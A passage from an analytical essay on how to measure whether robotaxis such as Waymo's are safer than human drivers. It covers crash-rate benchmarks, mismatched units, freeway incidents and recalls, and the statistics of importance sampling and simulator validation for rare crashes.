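| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin difference is 4% in the IIHS news release and 3% in the paper, apparently because of rounding. At the human rate we would expect 1.9 crashes over Waymo's 555,000 miles there, and its cars had two. The 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate, so we can learn almost nothing from the result. This error was random, and more miles fixed it. Waymo's record to June 2026 shows a clear reduction in injury crashes in Austin.

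The overall human rate and Waymo's rate give different weights to cities because people and Waymo's cars divide their miles differently among them. If human drivers had Waymo's mix of cities, we would expect them to have 192 crashes, and the reduction would be 67%, so this mismatch happens to be harmless.

How the incidents are coded matters far more. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymos. Counting all 372 gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers confidently coded as reportable gives 0.5 per million miles, 88% lower than the human rate.

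Teoh and colleagues call this subjectivity perhaps their chief limitation. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal data and found them for 16% of the incidents they had coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the reportable group. They conclude that their method, if anything, overcounts. But the not-reportable group is by far the largest, with 577 incidents, so about 92 of those involved police. Across all three groups, about 180 incidents involved police, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate.

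They also list other limits. The human data cover all vehicle types and all hours of the day, and the urban areas are larger than the areas Waymo served. Some of the official mileage figures changed sharply in 2024. The results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later, and reading every narrative will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Empty cars

Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, based on 14 Waymo crashes. For seven more crashes, nobody had recorded whether there was an injury. If someone was injured in all seven, the reduction would be 72%.

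Driverless cars also have fewer people inside to injure. Phil Koopman expects robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis. He assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, so it averages 0.5 occupants. A regular taxi with the same passengers averages 1.5 because it also has a driver.

In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% for occupied cars. If both groups had the higher injury rate, the total number of injury crashes would have been about 40% higher. Applying the same increase to Waymo's current record would shrink its 82% reduction in injury crashes to 75%. This adjustment is rough because it is based on small numbers.

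Whether to adjust for empty seats depends on the question. Empty seats help a city that wants fewer injuries per mile, but they aren't evidence of how well the cars drive. Waymo replies to this objection that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

### Crashes, vehicles and deaths

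A mismatch in units can also reverse a comparison. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then crash into each other. An analyst who counts this as one crash per 200 miles would judge a driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles to be twice as dangerous, although it crashed at the same rate as each human driver. The comparison is off by a factor equal to the average number of vehicles in a crash, about 1.8 in national police data.

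Scanlon and colleagues find this mistake in several studies, including a 2024 paper by Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA. It can combine with the reporting problem. Someone who compared all 372 driverless incidents in the IIHS data with human crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, would find Waymo about 3.3 times as dangerous as human drivers. But Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes in the same record.

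Death counts cause similar confusion. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in Bloomberg CityLab in January, Zipper (2026) argued that the case for robotaxis was much weaker than their supporters claimed. He cited Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then by the two deaths in crashes involving its cars. The result, one death per 63.5 million miles, is worse than the American average of one per 80 million.

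The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply whose author discloses that his or her wife works at Google, points out that this mixes two units. The human figure divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, but the Waymo figure charges each death entirely to one vehicle. There are two ways to make the units match:

| What each side counts | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate |
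|---|---|---|---|
| Full deaths for Waymo, deaths per total miles for humans | One per 63.5 million miles | One per 80 million | 26% higher |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | One per 63.5 million | One per 56 million | 12% lower |
| Each death divided among the vehicles in the crash | One per 270 million | One per 80 million | 70% lower |

Koopman favours the last method. The two crashes involved three and seven vehicles, so Waymo's share is a third of one death and a seventh of the other. Such shares, added up over all vehicles, equal the total number of deaths, so the result can be compared with the national rate. Waymo objects that this method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. But two crashes are too few to support any of the three comparisons, because chance could plausibly produce two when the expected number was anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2.

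According to the trucking magazine Land Line, Cummings studied Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and found "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no good reason, and a relatively high number of crashes. If phantom braking were a big problem for Waymo's driverless cars, we would expect other drivers to hit them from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers were. The 95% interval runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the reduction is uncertain, but a large increase is unlikely.

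### Which roads and areas

Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so comparing them with general human driving was unfair. The Argument answers that this makes Waymo's record more impressive, because San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. Liu's objection fails for the main published comparison, because Waymo already leaves freeways out of its human benchmarks.

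But researchers still have to choose which surface streets to use, and this choice can greatly change the human crash rate. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark by location.

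With the corrected IIHS rate, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and 71% instead of 82% across all its areas. Waymo's benchmark is better in principle, because dense city centres have more crashes than suburbs and its cars spend more time there. The IIHS benchmark is simpler, and Waymo did not design it. The reduction is large on either benchmark.

### Which human drivers

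Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for deciding whether its cars reduce today's crashes, but it doesn't show whether they drive as well as a careful person could. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and stress that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a system "safe".

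A careful-driver benchmark is hard to build because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Scanlon and colleagues describe one attempt by the researcher Noah Goodall. He used recordings of ordinary driving to estimate how much crash risk falls when a driver is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, then adjusted the overall crash rate accordingly.

Insurance claims make it easier to compare Waymo with newer cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The newer cars therefore had only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, so using them as the benchmark barely changes the result.

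Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found a lower crash rate for Waymo and a higher one for Cruise. In July 2026 a report circulating in New York reached the opposite conclusion about Waymo. Miller (2026) writes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three incidents behind the report's statistics was the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, which involved a stopped, empty Waymo. Even if the benchmark was sound, a rate based on three incidents has a relative error of 58%.

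A group of human drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's record. These crashes include ones that other people cause, which even a perfect driver cannot always avoid.

### A checklist, and what it leaves out

Researchers from universities, insurers, safety institutes and the industry have written the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which recommends that such studies match the crashes, driving conditions and units on both sides of the comparison, be open about their methods, and claim no more than the results support. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) states the general principle that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

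The checklist is a sensible way to address mistakes about units and thresholds, but it isn't wholly independent, because Scanlon and Kusano of Waymo helped write it, along with Teoh and Kidd of IIHS. Two careful teams can follow it and still choose very different benchmarks, as they did for San Francisco.

Liu's complaint that researchers "don't have the raw data" is partly out of date. Anyone can download Waymo's list of crashes and its breakdown of miles by small map cells. But the mileage figures still come from the company, and the IIHS study relied on them too. An outside audit would help, because overstated mileage would lower the calculated crash rate.

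Cummings argues that a safety claim also has to describe the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Cummings's objection matters little for measuring past crashes, because the record already reflects whatever help the cars received, but it matters more for predicting future ones. The old crash rate might no longer apply if Waymo spread the same staff over many more cars, or if many cars needed help at once, as may have happened when traffic lights failed in San Francisco in December 2025.

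Zipper's best point is that a rate per mile ignores changes in how much people drive. If self-driving cars were 20% safer but total driving grew by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo answers that driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. This greatly understates its own case, because at 18% of the human injury rate, 5.6 driverless miles produce as many injury crashes as one human mile. However, a robotaxi ride that replaces a train trip takes no human driver off the road, so it adds some risk however safe the car is.

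### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance system, alongside a national average. These are supervised miles, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the software would crash without a driver supervising, no matter how many billions of miles there are.

A fair comparison of Tesla's crash rate with the national rate also requires both to count the same kinds of crashes and cover similar cars and roads. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* describes how Tesla corrected its past reports in January 2023 by removing crashes it had counted twice and crashes in which no airbag or similar restraint had deployed. The national figure must therefore also exclude crashes without such a deployment. In Waymo's areas, human drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for police-reported crashes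 is 4.06. Comparing the first rate with the second would make an average driver look 2.5 times safer than average. Tesla's cars are also newer than most, and if their owners use the system mainly on freeways, the driving is easier. A fairer test would compare the same cars and drivers on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, told Zipper in January 2026 that there was not enough data on the Tesla or Zoox robotaxi services to draw any conclusions. Without published mileage, a short list of crashes could mean that the cars are safe or that they have hardly driven. Waymo's record is no substitute, since Tesla's cars use different software and sensors.

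### The next software version

Even a perfect comparison describes only the software that did the driving. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could make the cars far more dangerous overnight, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause. Waymo did not directly address that suggestion, but said it tests every major update thoroughly.

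Waymo pools all versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. It also says that recent miles dominate the total. This is partly true, since the first half of 2026 supplied 37% of the miles.

A dangerous update could go unnoticed for weeks. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars average 2.7 injury crashes a week. Suppose an update to the whole fleet doubled that rate. An analyst who looked only at the new miles would need about 14 million of them, or three to four weeks of driving, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the pooled record, the extra crashes from those weeks would raise the injury crash rate by only about 5%, less than its random error of 7%.

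Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious-injury crashes would take about 830 million miles, or four years at the current pace. Waymo would probably have replaced the software many times by then. Restarting the mile count after a software change, as Koopman proposes, is therefore practical for injury crashes but not for the most severe ones.

Scanlon and colleagues discuss several compromises, such as using only the most recent miles or giving them more weight. They prefer to publish results for several time windows, chosen before looking at the data. This would reveal large changes sooner. But someone still has to decide how relevant an old version's record is to a new one, and crash counts alone are not enough to decide that.

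### New cities and freeways

Moving to a new place raises the same problem. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but its published comparison covers only five areas. None of those five gets much snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence of how the cars would handle a snowy winter.

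A good record on one kind of road can fail to carry over to another, as happened with Waymo on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Waymo began restoring the service in late July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

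The problem came back on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

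The restriction is consistent with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, because that figure compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised a freeway crash rate and would count as safe driving in crash data. The regulator was reacting to a danger that a crash rate cannot measure until the danger causes a crash.

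Waymo says it plans to publish a separate freeway comparison once it has enough freeway miles, but it is collecting none during the pause. Getting enough miles to compare fatal crashes could take very long, because freeways are safer per mile than surface streets. Dividing the earlier national surface-street benchmark of 1.98 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles by 2.3, the ratio that Scanlon and colleagues found in large urban areas, gives a freeway benchmark of roughly 0.9. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 350 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are safer there, which is more than it has driven on all roads so far.

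## Can simulation supply the missing precision?

Simulation can make the random error in an estimated crash rate very small, because engineers can make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road. But the estimate is for simulated traffic, and developers lack the real crashes needed to show that it matches the rate on real roads.

Simulation is still attractive, because nobody gets hurt and engineers can test the newest version of the software before it carries a passenger.

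### Plain simulation is just faster driving

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates random traffic that resembles normal traffic, the software drives through it, and engineers count the crashes. Each run ends in a crash with some probability $p$. This is the Bernoulli model again, so the Cramér–Rao bound applies just as it does on the road. For a relative error of $\epsilon$, according to O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, the number of runs has to be about

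$$N=\frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of 10%, that means 100 expected crashes, as before.

The advantage of simulation is speed, and O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. Measuring the human benchmark rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles with a relative error of 10% takes 476 million miles, or 19 million hours at 25 miles an hour. At that simulator's top speed, a thousand processors would finish in about 26 days. Runs with simulated camera images took about 15 times as long, which could stretch the job to more than a year. Measuring a death rate would take about 19 times as many miles. Simulating this many miles is possible, but too slow to repeat for every software update.

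### Making crashes common

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal traffic, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. Let $x$ be everything that happens in one run, and let $P(x)$ be its probability in normal traffic. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is then $p=\sum_x P(x)I(x)$.

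Now we draw the runs from more dangerous traffic, in which $x$ has probability $q(x)$. To correct for the change, we give each crash the weight $W(x)=P(x)/q(x)$. If the new traffic makes a particular crash 1,000 times as likely, it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W(x_i)\,I(x_i)$$

Its average is $\sum_x q(x)\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}I(x)=p$, so it is unbiased. The only condition is that every crash that can happen in normal traffic can also happen in the dangerous traffic. The variance is

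$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2I(x)}{q(x)}-p^2\right)$$

The ideal choice is $q^*(x)=P(x)I(x)/p$. Under $q^*$, every run ends in a crash, and the different crashes keep their natural proportions. Every weight equals $p$, so a single run gives the exact answer and the variance is zero. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $p$, the probability we are trying to estimate, so engineers look for an approximation instead.

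Even a rough approximation can help enormously. Suppose $p$ is one in a million, so that plain simulation needs 100 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Suppose also that we find traffic in which 10% of runs crash, and that all crashes have the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁵, because a tenth of it is 10⁻⁶. The variance of one run is then

$$0.1\times(10^{-5})^2-(10^{-6})^2=9\times10^{-12}=9p^2$$

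For a relative error of 10% we need $9/n=0.01$, so 900 runs are enough. About 90 of them end in a crash.

This is consistent with the Cramér–Rao bound because we have changed the experiment. A run now crashes with probability $\nu=p/w$, where $w$ is the known weight. It provides $\nu/(1-\nu)$ units of information about $\ln p$, which is one ninth here, compared with about one millionth for a plain run. The 900 runs together provide 100 units, so the relative error can't be below $1/\sqrt{100}$, which is the 10% we calculated. The gain comes from knowing $w$, so if our value is 20% too low, the estimate will also be 20% too low, however many runs we add.

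### Uneven weights

Real samplers give different crashes different weights. If a share $r$ of the runs crash, and the weights of those crashes have a standard deviation of $c$ times their mean, the required number of runs is

$$n=\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{r}-1\right)$$

The weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each decision by each simulated driver, so long drives make the weights very uneven. Suppose each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The average squared weight is 2.7 after 100 decisions, but about 21,000 after 1,000. At ten decisions a second, one simulated driver makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. Liu and Feng say this growth is why most importance sampling methods could handle only short scenes with a few other road users.

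### What the methods have achieved

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated two kilometres of a California freeway with five other cars, controlled by a model trained on traffic videos. Using the cross-entropy method, they simulated a batch of runs, picked out the most dangerous ones, made similar traffic more likely in the next batch, and repeated the process. They measured danger by the time to collision, roughly the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course, and counted the runs in which it fell below a threshold.

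The final traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic, but the number of runs needed for a given precision depends on the variance, which fell by a factor of 2 to 16 in the test without camera images. Finding the right traffic also took 500,000 runs. For the rarest events, the 100,000 runs that followed gave about the same precision as 250,000 runs in normal traffic, so a single estimate would have taken fewer runs with plain simulation.

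*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) achieved much larger gains. Its simulated traffic behaves normally except at selected moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other ratios in the weight equal 1, which limits how uneven the weights become.

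Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and used only the critical time steps to make the training less noisy. In a related task, where a network had to cause as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3% of the steps. Training on all the steps made no progress. If only 0.7% of steps are critical, Liu and Feng's variance theorem predicts about 140 times less variance in the training updates. That factor assumes that an update's size is unrelated to whether the step is critical, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training.

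The paper's headline is a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, and its detailed results support this:

| Test | Plain runs needed | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
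| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Each test aimed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes in plain simulation. On the 400-metre highway, 0.32% of runs crashed, about 20,000 times the natural crash rate. If the runs had been weighted equally, about 9,300 would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long.

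Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of that highway, and the two crash rates agreed. But the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, which gives a relative error of 16%, so a bias of 10% or 20% could have gone unnoticed. On the test tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic, nobody could drive 25 million plain tests to check the results. By the formula above, at least a sixth of the track tests must have ended in a virtual crash, but each estimate may still depend on only a few dozen crashes.

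Other methods gain less on driving tasks. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, trained a neural network to recognise dangerous conditions, searched for the most likely point in each dangerous region, and sampled around those points. When one car cut in ahead of the automated car while another followed close behind, this method needed 2.4 times fewer runs than plain sampling. For a program that classifies traffic signs, it needed 43 times fewer, and they estimated about 650 times fewer when they made errors rarer. The speed-up is larger for rarer events mainly because plain sampling then needs so many more runs.

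Multilevel splitting estimates the crash probability in stages, without weights. Engineers define stages on the way to a crash, copy the runs that reach one stage, and continue from there. If a tenth of the runs get through each of six stages, the crash probability is one in a million, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to two cars moving into the same gap and estimates a collision probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, where plain simulation found no collisions.

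That zero is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why plain simulation also gave no collisions in an easier version of the test, where splitting gave 7.6 per million runs. The other results from plain simulation, such as 79 per million, suggest that it used about a million runs. If it did, and the splitting estimate were correct, the chance of seeing no collisions would be about 0.05%, so splitting may have overestimated the risk.

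### The newest tests

The same University of Michigan group wrote the main successor to the *Nature* paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They propose that an independent body should test a vehicle's driving software without access to its inner workings. Their Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in continuous simulated traffic.

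In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues report that Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, which they put at about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier study, estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles from about 6,000 runs.

These results are useful to anyone considering Autoware for the road, but they barely test whether the method can measure rare events. At one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation needs only about 33,000 miles to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10%. Waymo's injury crashes are more than 4,000 times rarer. A harder test would be to estimate the crash rate of a system as safe as Waymo's and compare the estimate with the system's record on the road.

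*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a system closer to a commercial product, an automated truck on a highway. In the tests, another vehicle cuts in while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two learning-based methods found failures where plain simulation found none. Finding these failures helps engineers fix the truck, but it doesn't measure how often the truck would fail.

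### When the sampler misses a kind of crash

Suppose a single number describes how another driver behaves, and this number follows a bell curve. A crash happens if the driver accelerates or brakes more than four standard deviations from the average. The true crash probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, half from acceleration and half from braking. Engineers who have thought only of sudden acceleration centre their sampler four standard deviations from the average, on the acceleration side.

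After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent relative error of 2%. This is half the true value, but the data show no sign of a problem because the chance that even one run contains a braking crash is about six in a trillion. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result.

The sampler is still unbiased, because it can produce a braking crash. A braking crash would appear in about one in 160 billion such experiments, with a weight of more than 20 billion. The resulting overestimates bring the average over all experiments up to the true value, but someone who runs the experiment once will almost certainly not see a braking crash.

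O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain a milder case. At one threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave 133 dangerous events per 100,000 runs, while their importance sampler gave 108. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and the sampler's estimate was also lower at two of the other three thresholds. Feng and colleagues ran into the problem during training. When the traffic learned from runs it had generated, crashes became more common, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting training runs from separate traffic that did not change.

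The Driving Intelligence Test has a related weakness. To decide which nearby car is most dangerous, it uses a model of human driving in place of the software under test. If the software fails in a situation that humans handle easily, nothing in the sampling method makes that situation come up more often. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

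Leaving a tenth of the runs in normal traffic caps every weight at 10, so an unexpected crash can't ruin the estimate. But these runs find a kind of crash that the other runs miss no faster than plain simulation would. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes a way to transform the inputs so that a sampler can reach separate failure regions more easily, though it still has to cover all of them.

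In their 2021 paper, Arief and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the crash probability instead. They draw the boundary of the dangerous region wide enough to include every crash, which works if making conditions worse never turns a crash into a safe run. The resulting limit is pessimistic. In the cut-in test of the 2022 paper, it was 5.3 times the true probability. With that margin, a car that had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers would appear to have only 4% fewer.

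### When the simulated traffic is wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the simulated normal traffic. They argue that this rate represents real-world safety because they built the simulated traffic from recordings of real driving. That is too optimistic, because the recordings contain few crashes and so are a poor guide to the behaviour that causes crashes.

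If a simulation makes a hazard too rare by some factor, it underestimates the rate of crashes from that hazard by the same factor. Suppose red-light running causes 40 of every 100 real crashes, and simulated drivers run red lights one-fifth as often as real drivers. The simulation then produces 8 of those crashes instead of 40, for a total of 68 instead of 100. Running more simulations would reduce the uncertainty around 68 without bringing the estimate closer to 100.

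A simulated crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by hazards the simulation leaves out. *TeraSim* gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by errors in detecting them. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

Wrong frequencies can also make the worse of two software versions look better. Suppose an update prevents all red-light crashes but causes 30% more of the other crashes. Crashes would fall from 100 to 78 on real roads but rise from 68 to 78 in the simulation, so engineers relying on the simulation would reject an update that makes the car safer.

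Liu and colleagues try to correct the frequencies using crash statistics. In Part I, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated mix of crash types resembles the real one. They assume that doubling the probability of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. Because this is only approximately true, they change each probability by at most a factor of two before each new run of the simulation.

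This is a clear improvement on traffic that hardly ever crashes. But different combinations of errors could produce the same mix of crashes, and crashes between human drivers do not show how people behave around a driverless car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide how each simulated crash develops, from the driver's intention to the emergency response. This should make individual crashes more realistic, but engineers still need to know how often each kind happens.

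### Checking a simulator against the road

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a formal check called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let $\hat\theta_r$ be the failure probability estimated from road tests and $\hat\theta_s$ the one from simulation. A simulator passes if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r|\le\epsilon\right)\ge1-\alpha$$

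for a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ and error risk $\alpha$. The difference between the estimates has three sources: chance in the simulation, chance on the road, and the simulator's own bias. More data reduce the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near-miss, or 3.4%, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. To pass, the simulator's rate must be within two percentage points of the road rate with 95% confidence. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%, still too low. The engineers then improve the simulator and get 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and it passes.

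Next they run 50,000 simulations and estimate the near-miss probability at 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. To allow for the simulator's possible bias, they widen this by two percentage points on each side, which gives a final interval from 0.7% to 5.0% with 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval from about 2.1% to 4.7%, by the same bell-curve approximation, so the simulation has made the answer less precise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a smaller tolerance to be useful.

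A smaller tolerance requires more road data. Suppose a crash has a probability of one in a million per scenario, and we want to certify the simulator to within half of that probability. Even if the simulator were perfect, we would need about 15 million road scenarios, with 15 crashes among them. Zhao and colleagues leave such rare failures to future work. They also note that a simulator can match the overall failure rate while producing different failures, and that missing a real hazard is much worse than showing a false one.

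Pairing each road test with a simulation of the same scene gives a more precise estimate from the same road data. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, so that engineers can measure the difference between the simulated and real results. They then use the average difference to correct the results of a larger set of simulations, a method statisticians call a control variate. In one test, 138 paired drives gave the same precision as 807 unpaired ones. The method works even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as its results correlate with the real ones.

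That test measured a distance, which has a value on every drive. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach with learned predictions, but its driving examples also measure distances. Crashes are harder to estimate because most drives have none. Suppose a road record contains 100 crashes, and the simulator reproduces 90 of them and adds 10 false ones. The correction then depends on 20 disagreements, so its standard error is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 crashes, compared with 10 for the road count alone. This is a real gain, but it requires a road record that already contains 100 crashes.

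If the road record contains no crashes, the rule of three applies again. To show that the crashes a simulator misses occur less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without such a crash.

### Scenarios or miles?

Developers often prefer scenario-based testing, in which they choose difficult situations and test each one. In mile-based testing, situations come up as often as in normal driving, either on the road or in a simulation. Zhao and colleagues use a model from software testing to compare how much risk remains under each method after engineers fix the failures they find, and neither method always leaves less risk.

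For example, suppose the software has one fault, which appears in a single kind of situation and causes a failure 1% of the time there. Engineers can run 10,000 tests. In scenario-based testing, they run 100 tests in each of 100 kinds of situation.

| | Situation makes up 0.1% of driving | Situation makes up 20% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that mile-based testing finds the fault | 10% | Almost 100% |
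| Chance that scenario-based testing finds it | 63% | 63% |
| Average remaining risk, mile-based | 9 failures per million situations | Almost none |
| Average remaining risk, scenario-based | 4 per million | 730 per million |

Scenario-based testing is better at finding the rare fault, but it leaves much more risk when the fault is common. The number of faults engineers have fixed is therefore a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of normal use. Fixing hundreds of those might improve safety less than fixing one common fault.

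Liu and colleagues use both approaches. Besides estimating a crash rate, they test 14 basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They vary the car's distance and speed, skip the trivial and the physically impossible cases, and require the software to avoid a collision in all the rest. Autoware.Universe passed on 6 of the 14 skills. Their confidence in a pass depends on assuming that software which handles one case will probably handle similar ones.

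Scenario tests can also give an overall failure probability. If situation $i$ makes up a share $v_i$ of normal driving and the software fails in it with probability $\theta_i$, then

$$\theta=\sum_i v_i\,\theta_i$$

This is importance sampling by category. Engineers can measure each $\theta_i$ as precisely as they like by running more tests, but they have to get the shares $v_i$ from real driving data.

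## Can near-misses and minor crashes stand in for serious ones?

Near-misses can make an estimated crash rate far more precise, but only if we know how often they turn into crashes. Similarly, minor crashes are evidence about serious injuries only if we know how often one leads to the other. Most of what researchers know about these links comes from human drivers, and early figures suggest that the links are different for driverless cars.

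### Counting near-misses as crashes

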